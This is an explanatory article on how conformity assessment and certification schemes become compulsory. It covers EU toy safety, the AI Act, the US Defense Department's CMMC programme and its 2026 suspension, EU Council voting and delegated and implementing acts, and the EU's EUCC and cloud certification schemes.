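# Mandatory conformity assessment for advanced AI models

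## What conformity assessment is and how a voluntary scheme becomes compulsory

Conformity assessment means checking a product, process or organisation against specified requirements. Governments rely on it for toys, machinery, pacemakers and other products that buyers cannot inspect for themselves, and makers may not sell many of these products until someone has checked them. Legislators in the EU, China and the United States have written or proposed comparable checks for artificial intelligence, including for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Some of these checks are voluntary, and how they might become compulsory depends on legal mechanisms much older than AI. Toys are the simplest example of how those mechanisms work.

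### One toy through the chain

For a wooden train for two-year-olds sold in the European Union, conformity assessment begins with a legal requirement. Under the EU's Toy Safety Directive of 2009, no toy for children under three may have parts that a child could swallow or inhale. That requirement is too general for a factory to measure a toy against, so a technical standard, EN 71, specifies a test. A tester pulls, twists and drops the train, then tries to fit any piece that has come off into a cylinder about 32 millimetres wide, roughly the size of a small child's throat. The train fails if any piece fits.

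EN 71 is a harmonised standard, a European technical standard that a standards body wrote at the European Commission's request to support a particular EU law. Makers do not have to follow it, but those who do gain the presumption of conformity, the legal rule that a product meeting a recognised standard counts as meeting the law's requirements until someone shows otherwise. An inspector who still thinks the train is dangerous has to prove it. The maker also knows before production starts what will be enough to comply.

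If harmonised standards cover all of the train's hazards, the maker may carry out a self-assessment, in which it checks its own product and declares that the product complies. This is still a self-assessment if the maker hires a laboratory to run the tests, because the maker signs for the result. A train with a novel feature that no standard covers needs a third-party assessment, in which a body independent of both maker and buyer examines a specimen. If the specimen passes, that body issues a certificate, and certification means this written statement by a third party that the product meets the requirements.

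Somebody also has to vouch for the assessors. Accreditation is formal recognition that an assessment body is competent and independent, and each EU country has a national accreditation body that grants it. A notified body is an assessment body that an EU member state has designated to carry out compulsory third-party assessments. (The name comes from the paperwork: the state notifies the Commission of its choice.)

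Once the maker has signed the declaration, it puts the CE mark on the train and may sell it in every member state. No official has to see the train first. The system therefore depends heavily on its last step, surveillance after sale, in which national authorities take trains from shops, test them, and order a recall if they find a safety defect such as loose wheels.

### Conformity assessment and licensing

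Conformity assessment differs from licensing. It works from fixed requirements, and a maker who meets them has a right to sell. A licence is permission from an authority. A company with a new medicine, for example, applies to a regulator, which weighs benefits against risks and may refuse, attach conditions or ask for another trial. The two can feel alike to a firm waiting on a notified body, but a notified body may refuse only because the product fails a requirement, not because it thinks the product is unneeded.

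Conformity assessment requires measurable criteria for what is good enough, written in advance, whereas licensing can use much vaguer criteria because it relies on the authority's judgement.

Conformity assessment designed for products suits advanced AI models poorly. A toy train has one intended purpose, but a general-purpose model may draft contracts and write software, so there is no single use to test it for. The train also stays the same after it leaves the factory, whereas developers go on updating a model after release and customers connect it to new tools or train it further. And few tests of AI models have an agreed pass mark, unlike the cylinder test for small toy parts. The EU's AI Act, which began as product-safety legislation, reflects these difficulties. *Conformity Assessments under the EU AI Act* (Serban, Rovilos and Demetzou, 2025) explains that the Act's conformity assessment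 applies only to high-risk AI systems, a category based on use, such as in recruitment or medical devices. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which for models that pose systemic risks include evaluating the model, reducing its risks and reporting serious incidents.

### Four ways to compulsion

Many assessment schemes start out voluntary. The most direct way to make one compulsory is to pass a statute that names the assessment and forbids sale without it. The toy directive does this, and so does the AI Act for high-risk systems. Everyone can read the obligation in the law, but the legislature has to decide at the outset which products need which check, and changing that decision usually requires another law.

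A statute can instead let an executive body decide whether and when to make a voluntary scheme compulsory, with no need for a new statute. According to *EU Certification Cornerstone*, a page from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, certification under the EU Cybersecurity Act is voluntary, but newer EU laws refer to the same certificates as a way to show compliance, and a certificate can create a presumption of compliance with those laws. One of them, the Cyber Resilience Act, also empowers the Commission to require a certificate for certain critical products, unless Parliament or the member states object.

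A government that buys on a large scale can also put pressure on suppliers by refusing to buy from any that lack the certificate. Going without it is still legal, but the supplier loses the government as a customer, and a firm that makes missile parts may have no other.

Finally, refusing certification can become too costly even when no law or public contract requires it. No general law requires a software company to hold an information-security certificate such as ISO 27001, but a company has little choice if its corporate clients and insurers all ask for one.

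### CMMC: compulsion by contract

The US Defense Department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme works through the department's purchasing. The department got most of the way to making outside certification compulsory, then stopped.

The department, which the Trump administration has rebranded the Department of War, buys from about 200,000 private companies. Many keep sensitive but unclassified government information on their own computers. Since 2016 contractors have had to meet 15 basic security requirements for ordinary contract information and 110 for controlled unclassified information, such as an engineering drawing of an aircraft part. For years the department mostly relied on contractors' own assurances that they complied. In 2019 its Inspector General found that companies were not consistently doing what their contracts required. GAO's *Defense Contractor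 Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, recounts that Congress ordered a consistent framework in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2020, and that the department set up CMMC that year. For most firms the programme added no new security duties, only a duty to show that they were meeting the existing ones.

Getting from there to actual contracts took five years. The first version had five levels and relied heavily on outside assessors. Small firms, roughly three-quarters of the supply base, objected to the cost and complexity. According to HSToday's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II, Launches 60-Day Review*, the Biden administration reviewed the programme in 2021, cut the levels to three and let many more contractors assess themselves, after which rulemaking kept it largely on hold until late 2025. The revised scheme looked like this:

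| Level | Information the firm holds | Security requirements | Who assesses, and how often | Planned start in contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary contract information | 15 | The firm itself, every year | November 2025 |
| 2, self-assessed | Controlled information not related to defence | 110 | The firm itself, every three years | November 2025 |
| 2, certified | Defence-related controlled information | 110 | An accredited outside body, every three years | November 2026 |
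| 3 | Critical controlled information | 134 | The department's own assessment centre, every three years | 2027 |

A fourth phase, in 2028, was to extend the requirements to all applicable contracts.

The Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2025), a procurement rule that took effect on 10 November 2025, makes CMMC compulsory. Before awarding a contract, the contracting officer checks a government database and may not make the award if the bidder has no current CMMC status at the required level. A firm at Level 2 or 3 with a few gaps can win a contract on a conditional status, but must close the gaps within 180 days. Purchases consisting solely of off-the-shelf commercial goods are exempt. The rule also covers subcontractors that handle the protected information on their own systems, so it reaches machine shops that may never have dealt with the Pentagon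 directly.

In December 2025 there were 92 authorised assessment bodies and 633 certified assessors. GAO warned in March 2026 that the department had no documented plan for what to do if private assessors could not meet demand. Officials answered that they could waive the requirement, but GAO thought frequent waivers might undermine the programme. By August 2026, according to The Cyber AB (2026), the non-profit that accredits the assessment bodies, the numbers had grown to over 110 bodies and over 1,100 assessors, and about 2,000 contractors had a Level 2 certificate.

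*Only 1,042 of 76,598 Companies Have CMMC Level 2 Certification*, from the IT vendor Infonaligy, puts the number of firms that need certification at 76,598, so 2,000 is a small share. The count stayed low because contractors were not ready to be assessed, not because assessors were scarce. ISI's *CMMC Bottleneck* reports that assessors completed 125 certifications in February 2026 and had capacity for 1,496. Both firms sell help with CMMC, so their figures deserve some caution, but together they suggest a shortage of assessors still to come. Certifying 76,598 firms every three years means about 2,100 assessments a month, well above the February capacity, and firms that waited until the deadline would all have needed assessment at once.

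On 13 July 2026, four months before outside certification was due to begin, the Department of Defense suspended it. MeriTalk's *DOD CMMC Task Force Seeks Industry Input on Cybersecurity Reforms* reported that the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" and "severe shortages in third-party assessment capacity" for driving away small firms and newcomers. Congress had ordered a framework, but the department had set the timetable itself, so it could suspend certification with two memoranda. Under these, according to National Law Review's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements*, officials were to remove outside certification from open solicitations and, in time, from contracts already signed. The security requirements and self-assessment stayed in force, and the department said it would supplement self-assessment with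 selected inspections of its own.

Whether cost justified the pause depends on whether one means the cost of the assessment or of the security measures being assessed. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that Lyndon Lattie, who runs a five-person company, told a House hearing on 18 November that the company had been quoted just under $200,000 for Level 2. That sum covered preparation and repairs as well as the assessor, while the department's own estimates for assessments alone had ranged from about $4,000 to $118,000. Industry replies to the department's request for comment also suggest that assessors' fees are only part of the burden. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) puts the number of replies at over 1,100, with more than half in favour of the pause. According to internal summaries of 997 of them,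 which Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause* relays from press reports, respondents often complained about software licences, specialised systems, documentation and uncertainty over which information needs protecting, and some named assessors' fees. But much of the cost beyond those fees is for security measures that contractors had been obliged to take since long before CMMC, and suspending outside assessments does not remove it. If many firms discovered that cost only when an assessor was about to visit, that is a reason to keep outside assessments.

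The Cyber AB made roughly this case when it told the department that self-assessment had already failed. It said its own self-assessments had been less rigorous than the outside assessment that followed, partly because security staff who report gaps to their bosses appear to be reporting their own shortcomings. The organisation has a stake in the outcome, but the incentive it describes is real enough, and the Inspector General's 2019 findings fit it.

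In the meantime, self-declaration relies on the threat of prosecution for false statements. The US False Claims Act lets the government recover money from contractors who knowingly bill it on false pretences. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) describes a case that two related companies, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, settled on 3 November 2026. The Justice Department alleged missing security plans, missing controls and inaccurate assessments, and did not need to point to an actual breach. A $13 million settlement should get other contractors' attention. But the alleged failures lasted from January 2018 to October 2024, and an outside assessor on a three-year cycle would have had at least two chances to catch them.

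By late 2026 the programme was still in its first phase. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported on 27 October that the department's task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps. According to Hive Systems, the options included clearer marking of sensitive information, credit for work done under other security frameworks, and a narrower restart of outside certification. The department had approved none of them by the end of October, and the pause was still in place at the November hearing.

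Canada is moving towards the stage that the Pentagon backed away from. MLT Aikins' *New Cyber Security Certification For Defence Suppliers* (2026) describes a three-level Canadian scheme very similar to the Pentagon's. Self-assessment began appearing in selected defence contracts in summer 2026, and assessment by accredited outside bodies is due to follow from spring 2027.

Even in the United States, the pause has not released everyone, because large contractors can still demand certification that the government no longer requires. A machine shop that depends on one of these contractors still needs its certificate. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports a summer 2026 survey by Redspin, a company that sells CMMC assessments. Only 23.3% of the prime contractors that answered were relaxing their certification demands on subcontractors, and another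 39.5% had not decided. Among subcontractors, 76.6% had heard nothing from their prime contractor about the pause.

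## How the EU makes a certificate compulsory and where governments can block it

The Pentagon could suspend outside certification with two memoranda because it had set the timetable itself. No EU office has that much freedom. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws and later fills in their details. The Council, where a minister from each of the 27 member states votes, and the directly elected European Parliament pass the laws and supervise the details. A government that dislikes a compulsory certificate can fight it before the law passes, and again when the Commission uses its powers under the law. Its chances are much better at the first stage, because a law needs a large majority to pass, while some Commission measures take effect unless a large majority rejects them.

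### Passing the law

Most EU product rules rest on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (2012), which lets Parliament and the Council replace differing national rules with common ones for the sake of the internal market. Supporters of a compulsory certificate can argue that makers would otherwise face up to 27 different national checks.

The Commission starts the procedure with a proposal. Parliament adopts a position, and the Council either accepts it or adopts its own. If the two positions differ, a second reading follows, with a three-month deadline for each institution. If they still disagree, a conciliation committee has six weeks to agree on a joint text. The proposal fails if the committee cannot agree or if either institution does not approve the joint text. The first reading has no deadline, so governments that cannot agree may leave a proposal pending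 for years.

The Council approves a law by qualified majority. Under Article 16 of the Treaty on European Union (2020), that means at least 55% of the member states (15 of 27), representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Abstaining has the same effect as voting no, because the thresholds are shares of all members and of the whole population.

No single state, however large, has a veto under these rules. Every state would have one if the law were based on Article 115, the neighbouring internal market provision, which requires unanimity. The choice of legal basis therefore matters a good deal to a government that expects to be alone in opposing the law.

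To defeat a proposal, governments need a blocking minority, a group of states large enough to prevent a qualified majority. Any 13 states can do this, whatever their size, because they leave at most 14 in favour. A smaller group can do it if it has at least four members and represents more than 35% of the EU's population.

Governments in the Council can block a Commission proposal more easily than they can rewrite it. Under Article 293, the Council needs unanimity to amend a proposal against the Commission's will, except in conciliation and a few budgetary matters. Suppose 20 governments would accept a certificate scheme if makers could assess themselves, but the Commission insists on third-party assessment. The 20 cannot vote the change through on their own, but they can refuse to pass the law as it stands, and the Commission may alter its proposal at any time until the Council has acted.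 A blocking minority is therefore often most useful for bargaining over changes to the proposal.

### Counting to 35%

The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025) contains the population figures for votes in 2026. It puts the EU's population at 452,162,974, and the states in favour of a law must represent 293,905,933 of those people. Opposing states that rely on population to block a law must therefore represent just over 158.25 million.

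| States that withhold support | Number of states | Population (millions) | Share of EU population | Can they block a law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, France, Italy | 3 | 211.8 | 46.8% | No |
| Germany, France, Italy, Malta | 4 | 212.3 | 47.0% | Yes |
| Germany, France, Ireland, Luxembourg | 4 | 158.3 | 35.0% | Yes |
| The 13 smallest states | 13 | 43.3 | 9.6% | Yes |

Germany, France and Italy cannot block a law on their own, even though the other 24 states represent only 53.2% of the population, well below the 65% normally required for a qualified majority. A blocking minority must include at least four Council members. If it does not, the treaty treats the qualified majority as reached and the law passes. This rule keeps the three biggest countries from controlling the Council between them, but the protection is weak because they need only one more partner, even one as small as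 Malta, which has 0.13% of the population.

Germany, France, Ireland and Luxembourg can clear the population threshold without Italy, but only by about 1,560 people. The Council updates the population figures every January, so a revision could put these four countries below the threshold.

EU Monitor's *European Council decides by qualified majority* explains that states short of a blocking minority can still ask to postpone a decision while the Council looks for a solution, provided they reach 55% of what a block requires. Measured by population, that threshold is about 19% of the EU, so Germany, with 18.5%, falls just short on its own.

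### Delegated acts: a majority to say no

Once a law is in force, the Commission can often supplement or amend its non-essential parts without a new legislative procedure. It does this through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the law itself must settle all essential elements and define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the delegation. The Commission can therefore make a certificate compulsory this way only if legislators have already decided that it may, and for what sort of product, as they did for critical products in the Cyber Resilience Act.

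From then on, Parliament and the Council have to object to stop an act, rather than vote to pass it. The Commission consults national experts, adopts the act and sends it to both institutions, and it enters into force if neither objects in time. The Council of the European Union's *Implementing and delegated acts*, an official guide, gives the usual period for objections as two months, which can be extended. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 97*, it is three months, with a possible three more.

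Parliament needs a majority of all its members to stop the act, which has meant 361 of 720 since 2024. Members who are absent or abstain therefore in effect help the Commission.

To object, the Council needs a larger qualified majority than it needs to pass a law. Article 238(2) raises the required share of states from 55% to 72% whenever the Council is not acting on a Commission proposal, which is the case for an objection. The population share stays at 65%. With 27 members, 72% means 20 states, the number also given in a Commission statement from February 2022 reprinted by EU Reporter.

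Germany, France, Italy and Malta could block a law by themselves, but to block a delegated act they would need 16 more governments representing at least another 81.6 million people. Even 19 objecting governments, more than two-thirds of the total, would be too few. A certificate requirement with too much opposition to pass as a law could therefore take effect as a delegated act if Parliament did not object either.

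The Council occasionally does gather enough votes to block a delegated act. In March 2019 the Commission adopted one on the systems through which vehicles exchange data with each other and with road equipment. The Council of the European Union's *Decision to raise objections to the delegated act* (2019) describes how opposition grew. At first only four delegations sent in legal and technical concerns. They asked for an opinion from the Council's lawyers, and the Council extended the deadline for objecting from 13 May to 13 July to allow time for it. On 26 June seven delegations intended to object, four supported the act, and many were undecided. By 4 July the chair of the ambassadors' committee could conclude that there was a majority for objecting. The Council formally objected on 8 July, with 21 member states against the act, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council confirms objection to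 delegated act* (2019). That was exactly the number needed, since an objection required 72% of the member states, which rounds up to 21 of the 28 that then included the United Kingdom.

A more famous attempt to block a delegated act failed in both Parliament and the Council. In 2022 the Commission used such an act to add some nuclear and gas activities to the taxonomy, the EU's list of investments that count as environmentally sustainable. Linklaters' *EU next steps on taxonomy delegated act on nuclear and natural gas* reports that 278 members of Parliament voted against the act and 328 for it, with 33 abstentions. Opponents needed 353 votes at the time, so outvoting the supporters would not have been enough by itself. Agence Europe's *EU taxonomy* (2022) explains that too few member states opposed the act to block it in the Council. The European Commission (2022) recorded that the scrutiny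 period ended on 11 July without any objection, and the act applied from January 2023.

Austria and Luxembourg had said they would go to court. Any government can challenge an act within two months of its publication, for instance on the ground that the Commission has exceeded its powers. A government can sue alone, but under Article 278 makers have to comply with the act during the case unless the court suspends it. Parliament and Council can also revoke the Commission's delegated power where the law provides for this, by the same majorities they need for an objection.

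### Implementing acts: the committee and the missing opinion

An implementing act is a Commission measure that sets uniform conditions for applying an EU law, usually after a vote in a committee of member states. It cannot change the law. A legislature might, for example, require a certificate for certain products and leave the content of the certification scheme to implementing acts. The long-disputed EU certificate for cloud services would be set out in an implementing act. Article 291 is the legal basis for these acts, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 182/2011* (2011) sets the committee's rules.

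The regulation contains two procedures. In the advisory procedure, the committee votes by simple majority, and the Commission must consider its opinion but does not have to follow it. Governments can block a measure only under the examination procedure, which generally applies to measures of general scope and to those on safety or security.

A Commission official chairs the committee without a vote and normally gives members at least 14 days' notice of a meeting. Members vote under the rule used for laws the Commission proposes, which requires 55% of member states representing 65% of the EU population. Approval and rejection both require this majority, so the committee often reaches neither. The chair may also collect votes in writing, in which case silence counts as agreement, but any member can usually insist on a meeting instead.

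| Result of the vote | First committee | Appeal committee |
|---|---|---|
| Positive opinion: a qualified majority in favour | The Commission must adopt the act | The Commission must adopt the act |
| Negative opinion: a qualified majority against | The Commission may not adopt the act | The Commission may not adopt the act |
| No opinion: no qualified majority either way | The Commission may adopt the act, with exceptions | The Commission may adopt the act, with one exception for trade measures |

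A missing opinion normally leaves the Commission free to go ahead. Under Article 5(4) of the regulation, it bars adoption in these cases:

- The act is about taxes, financial services, health or safety (of people, animals or plants), or a type of import restriction called a definitive multilateral safeguard measure.
- The underlying law rules out adoption without an opinion.
- A simple majority of the committee's members, 14 of 27, opposes the act.

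The health and safety rule matters most for conformity assessment. An act on how to test pacemakers clearly concerns human health, but it is less clear that an act on cloud security does. One could argue either way about a test for dangerous capabilities in an AI model, depending on which dangers it covers. Legislators who want to be sure that governments can hold up such an act can write the bar into the law.

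If the committee gives a negative opinion, or gives no opinion in a case where that bars adoption, the Commission can bring an amended draft to the same committee within two months or take the draft to the appeal committee within one month. The appeal committee also consists of member state representatives, whose seniority the chair agrees with the member states, and it votes by the same majority. It normally meets between two and six weeks after the referral and must deliver its opinion within two months.

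If the appeal committee gives no opinion, the Commission may adopt the act, unless it imposes those import restrictions. The health and safety rule can therefore delay an act, but it doesn't let a minority of states block it permanently. Suppose Germany, France, Italy and Malta oppose an implementing act on tests for medical devices. The other 23 states represent only 53% of the population, too little for a positive opinion, and because the act concerns health and safety, the Commission can't yet adopt it. The Commission then goes to the appeal committee. If the votes are the same there, it may adopt the act. The four states have gained about three months, and possibly some concessions if the Commission preferred to amend its draft. To block the act permanently, they would need 11 more states to join them, and the whole group would have to represent at least 65% of the population.

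Committee statistics fit this reading. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission on the Working of Committees during 2013* gives the health and safety rule as one of the main reasons why drafts reach the appeal committee. Of 23 drafts that the Commission had referred, 21 concerned health and consumer protection. According to Parltrack's summary of the report for 2018, the appeal committee discussed 12 drafts that year and delivered no opinion on any of them, and the Commission adopted 11. Appeals have rarely produced a decision that governments could not reach in the first committee, and have mostly left the Commission to make the decision and take the blame for it.

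The Commission does have political reasons to hold back. In a recital to Regulation 182/2011, the legislators recorded that on sensitive subjects such as consumer health and food safety, the Commission will avoid, "as far as possible", going against a predominant position in the appeal committee. The promise is weak, but if 14 governments oppose an act, which is too few for a negative opinion, they can at least cite the recital.

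Parliament and the Council as institutions have less influence over implementing acts than over delegated acts. Either can tell the Commission that a draft implementing act exceeds the Commission's powers. The Commission must then review the draft but can keep it unchanged. In 2018, Parliament adopted nine resolutions raising this objection and the Council adopted none.

A law can also let the Commission adopt an implementing act on urgent grounds before consulting the committee. The act applies at once, for up to six months unless the law sets another period, and the chair must submit it to the committee within 14 days. Under the examination procedure, the Commission must repeal the act if the committee's opinion is negative, but the act stays in force if the committee gives no opinion. Opponents therefore need a qualified majority to end it early. This is the fastest route to a compulsory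 check on a product that suddenly proves dangerous.

### Limits that work like vetoes

Governments that lose all these votes still have some room to resist, because parts of the system depend on each state separately.

A government's strongest protection against a compulsory certificate is national security, which under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". The EU can require a certificate for software that companies sell across the internal market, but it cannot decide how a country's intelligence service protects its secrets, so EU product laws usually exempt defence and national security. A government can rely on this exemption without the support of other member states. During negotiations, it can also argue that a proposed certificate intrudes on national security and threaten to challenge the law in court if the others go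 ahead.

Judges decide how far the national security argument extends. In a 2020 case on the retention of phone and internet data, the Court of Justice held that a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. A government would probably struggle to exempt an ordinary office program from certification just because civil servants use it. Many other cases are less clear, including cloud services that hold government records and AI models that both companies and armed forces use.

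A government can also challenge the standards that makers rely on. Under the EU's 2012 standardisation regulation, a member state may lodge a formal objection if it thinks a harmonised standard does not fully meet the law's requirements. The Commission, rather than the objecting government, then decides the outcome after consulting a committee of member states. It may refuse to list the standard in the EU's Official Journal, restrict the listing or withdraw it.

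If the objection succeeds, the legal duty remains, but the presumption of conformity no longer applies. The maker of the wooden train would then need a third-party assessment. An objection can therefore make compliance harder for all makers, including those in the objecting country, so it is a poor tool for a government that wants lighter rules.

Safeguard clauses let a state act against a product that has already passed its assessment. Article 114(10) provides for these clauses where appropriate. Under them, a state can take provisional measures for non-economic reasons such as public security or human health, subject to EU review. For example, an authority might withdraw a certified toy from sale because it is injuring children, and the review would then settle whether the restriction was justified. A certified product can therefore be kept out of part of the EU market if a government finds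 a danger and can justify the restriction to the Commission.

States can sometimes keep stricter laws as well. If a country already has national rules when the EU harmonises a field, it may ask to keep them on grounds that include public security and health. Introducing new rules afterwards is much harder, because this requires new scientific evidence about the environment or the working environment, and a problem specific to that country that arose after the EU measure. The Commission has six months to approve or reject either kind of request, extendable by up to six more in complex cases that pose no danger to human health. If it does not decide in time, the rules count as approved. A country that already had its own compulsory test for AI models would therefore be in a stronger legal position than one that proposed a test after harmonisation. Neither could use these provisions to exempt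 its companies from an EU certificate, because the provisions cover keeping or adding national requirements.

Finally, a state can decline to designate notified bodies. EU product laws generally require each state to have an authority for designating them, but the state does not have to designate any if no suitable laboratory applies or the authority is not satisfied with the applicants. One government's refusal changes little, since a maker may use a notified body in any member state. But if many countries were slow or reluctant to designate, there would be too few bodies to issue the certificates required for sale, and legislators would have to postpone the deadline or let products disappear from the market.

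## Cybersecurity certification in the EU

The EU's cybersecurity certificates for digital products and services are a good test of these procedures because the law behind them provides for both voluntary and compulsory use. One scheme, for products such as firewalls and smart cards, has been open to manufacturers since 2025. Another, for cloud services, has been delayed for years because governments disagree over whether certified providers must be beyond the reach of foreign courts. Neither certificate is compulsory across the EU, but the Commission has powers that could make either one compulsory, and governments have negotiated with that in mind.

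### The 2019 Cybersecurity Act

The Cybersecurity Act of 2019 set up a procedure for writing certification schemes but created no certificate itself. Each scheme sets requirements and tests for a class of information and communications technology (ICT). Certification is voluntary "unless otherwise specified by Union law or Member State law", under Article 56 of the consolidated text on EUR-Lex (2025), the EU's legal database.

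A member state can make an EU cybersecurity certificate compulsory at home where the EU has not harmonised the requirements. Prighter's *Recital 91*, a reprint of one of the Cybersecurity Act's explanatory passages, states that it may do so by adopting national technical rules that require certification under a European scheme. A government may also ask for the certificate when it buys products or services, much as the Pentagon asks its contractors for certification.

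A scheme usually starts with a request from the Commission to ENISA. The agency sets up a working group of officials and industry experts, consults the public and drafts a candidate scheme. The European Cybersecurity Certification Group (ECCG), made up of representatives of the national authorities, gives an opinion on the draft. ENISA must take "utmost account" of that opinion but need not follow it, and may send the draft to the Commission even if the ECCG has not given an opinion. The Commission may then adopt the scheme through an implementing act, but does not have to.

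Each scheme can offer up to three assurance levels:

| Level | Attacks the evaluation has in view | Minimum evaluation | Who vouches for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Known basic risks | Review of the technical documentation | An accredited assessment body, or the maker itself if the scheme allows self-assessment |
| Substantial | Attackers with limited skills and resources | Check for publicly known vulnerabilities, and tests that the security functions work | An accredited assessment body |
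| High | State-of-the-art attacks by skilled, well-resourced attackers | The same checks, plus penetration testing, in which testers try to break in | The national certification authority, or an assessment body acting with its approval or under its delegation |

A scheme can also reserve its basic and substantial certificates for public bodies, if there is a good reason.

The Act clearly leaves room for mandatory certification. Article 56(3) requires the Commission to assess, at least every two years, whether a specific scheme should become mandatory "through relevant Union law". The Commission must weigh the cost to makers and users against the gain in security, consult governments and industry, and consider what small firms can manage. It must then identify the products and services that a mandatory scheme should cover, and propose the quickest and most efficient way to make the change.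 But the article does not empower the Commission to make a scheme mandatory, so another law has to do that. The timetable was also optimistic, since the first assessment was due by 31 December 2023 and the Commission had not adopted any scheme by then.

### What happens when the committee cannot agree

Before adopting a scheme, the Commission must put it to a vote in a committee of member states that is separate from the ECCG. The vote follows the examination procedure, so it may well end without an opinion if the scheme is disputed.

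If the first committee gives no opinion, Article 66(2) of the Act applies point (b) of Article 5(4) of Regulation 182/2011, the exception for laws that rule out adoption without an opinion. The cross-reference is slightly circular, because point (b) only refers back to what the underlying law provides, but no other reading seems plausible. A missing opinion therefore stops a cybersecurity scheme at that stage, whether or not the scheme concerns health or safety.

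A blocking minority can thus delay a scheme until the appeal committee has met. The Commission could then adopt it anyway, though it has rarely wanted to overrule large member states on a matter so close to national security.

### The Common Criteria scheme

The first scheme, the EUCC, could build on an existing standard, the Common Criteria, which is an international method for evaluating the security of ICT products. The maker of a firewall, for example, writes down what the product should protect and against which threats. A laboratory tests those claims to an agreed depth, and a certification body reviews the laboratory's work before it issues the certificate. The certificate is only as informative as the claims, so large buyers often specify a standard set of claims that the product has to meet.

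The EUCC is an EU cybersecurity certification scheme based on the Common Criteria, an international standard. According to the European Commission's *EU cybersecurity certification framework*, European bodies had already been issuing certificates based on this standard for almost 30 years. The EUCC covers routers, operating systems, databases and the chips in passports, among other products. It offers only the "substantial" and "high" assurance levels, which rules out self-assessment. The Commission adopted the scheme in January 2024, and manufacturers could use it from 27 February 2025.

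Even this scheme took nearly five years from the passing of the Act. In the explanatory memorandum to *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026), its proposal to replace the 2019 Act, the European Commission attributes the framework's delays to procedural limits, fragmentation among member states, the pandemic and the difficulty of turning technical drafts into legal acts. ENISA produced its first draft of the EUCC in about a year, so most of the time was spent on later steps.

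An EU certificate is valid in every member state. Under Article 57 of the Act, national schemes for the same products lose their effect on a date set in the implementing act, and governments may not introduce new ones. Governments gave up little in the case of the Common Criteria, because the European countries with the most experience already accepted each other's certificates under the SOG-IS agreement.

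Certificates are recognised less consistently outside the EU. More than 30 countries, including the United States and Japan, belong to the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement. Members accept one another's certificates, but only up to a modest depth of evaluation unless a jointly agreed set of requirements applies. If a European laboratory spends months attacking a passport chip to test it, non-EU members may therefore recognise only a small part of that work. Every EU scheme must set conditions for mutual recognition with non-EU countries, and the 2026 proposal would allow recognition based on equivalence.

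### Two powers to compel

The Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, which sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU, gives the Commission one way to make such certificates compulsory. Under Article 8, the Commission can adopt delegated acts that require a European certificate, at "substantial" level or higher, for products in three critical categories. These are hardware devices with security boxes (tamper-resistant enclosures), smart meter gateways and similar devices for advanced security purposes, and smart cards and comparable chips.

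The Commission can use this power only if a certification scheme for the product already exists and makers are able to use it. It must first assess the effect on the market, including whether member states have the capacity to run the scheme, and consult the ECCG and others. It must then give makers at least six months to adapt, unless an urgent reason justifies a shorter period. The check on capacity is sensible, given what happened to the Pentagon's certification programme, but six months is not long if every maker of smart meter gateways needs a laboratory at the same time.

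The Commission does not appear to have used its power to require certification of critical products by delegated act. Most of the Cyber Resilience Act's obligations apply only from December 2027. Even without a delegated act, self-assessment will not be enough for critical products, so requiring the certificate would only remove makers' choice between several forms of third-party assessment.

Article 24 of the 2022 NIS2 Directive applies to customers rather than makers. NIS2 sets cybersecurity duties for "essential" and "important" entities, such as power companies, hospitals and banks.

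| | Cyber Resilience Act, Article 8 | NIS2 Directive, Article 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Makers of critical products | Essential and important entities |
| What the Commission can require | A European certificate for the product | Use of certified products, services or processes, or a certificate for the entity |
| Main condition | A scheme exists and makers can use it | Evidence of insufficient cybersecurity |
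| Preparation | Assessment of market impact, and consultation | Impact assessment and consultation |
| Transition | At least six months, unless urgent | An implementation period, with no set minimum |
| Can one state act alone? | Not under this article | Yes, it may require its entities to use certified products, services or processes |

For cloud services, Article 24 of NIS2 matters more than the Cyber Resilience Act, which mainly covers products. Article 24 lets the Commission or a national government require hospitals, for example, to use certified cloud services. A provider without the certificate could then no longer sell to those hospitals, but could still sell to everyone else.

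### The cloud scheme

The Commission asked ENISA for a cloud certification scheme, the EUCS, in late 2019. ENISA published a first draft in December 2020. It set detailed technical requirements and obliged providers to disclose where they kept data, but it did not require them to be immune from foreign law.

France wanted that requirement, with support from Italy and Spain. In 2022 Denmark, Estonia, Greece, Ireland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden set out their objections in a joint paper. Germany was close to the French position at first but later became more doubtful.

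France was mainly concerned about American providers, which dominate the European market. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, an American court can order a provider to hand over data in its possession or control, even if the server is in Frankfurt. Penetration testing cannot detect that risk, because the provider itself would hand over the data. Encryption helps when a customer only stores data and keeps the keys, but a provider generally needs access to readable data to do useful computing with it. So a hospital might pay for a service certified at the "high" level and still have no protection against a foreign government with a warrant. French officials could also point to Article 51 of the Cybersecurity Act, which lists protection of data against "unauthorised" access and disclosure among the objectives of a scheme. In their view, access that EU law does not permit is unauthorised, even if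 an American court has ordered it.

The opposing governments' best argument was that excluding American companies from the top certificate should be decided in a law, which ministers and Parliament debate in public, rather than in the annex to an implementing act. The Cybersecurity Act defines the high level by the skill and resources of attackers and has no test based on a provider's nationality. Exclusion would affect trade, defence ties and the price of cloud services for every ministry and hospital that needed a certified service. The governments also worried that European providers might not be able to match the excluded services, leaving customers with worse security in exchange for immunity from foreign law.

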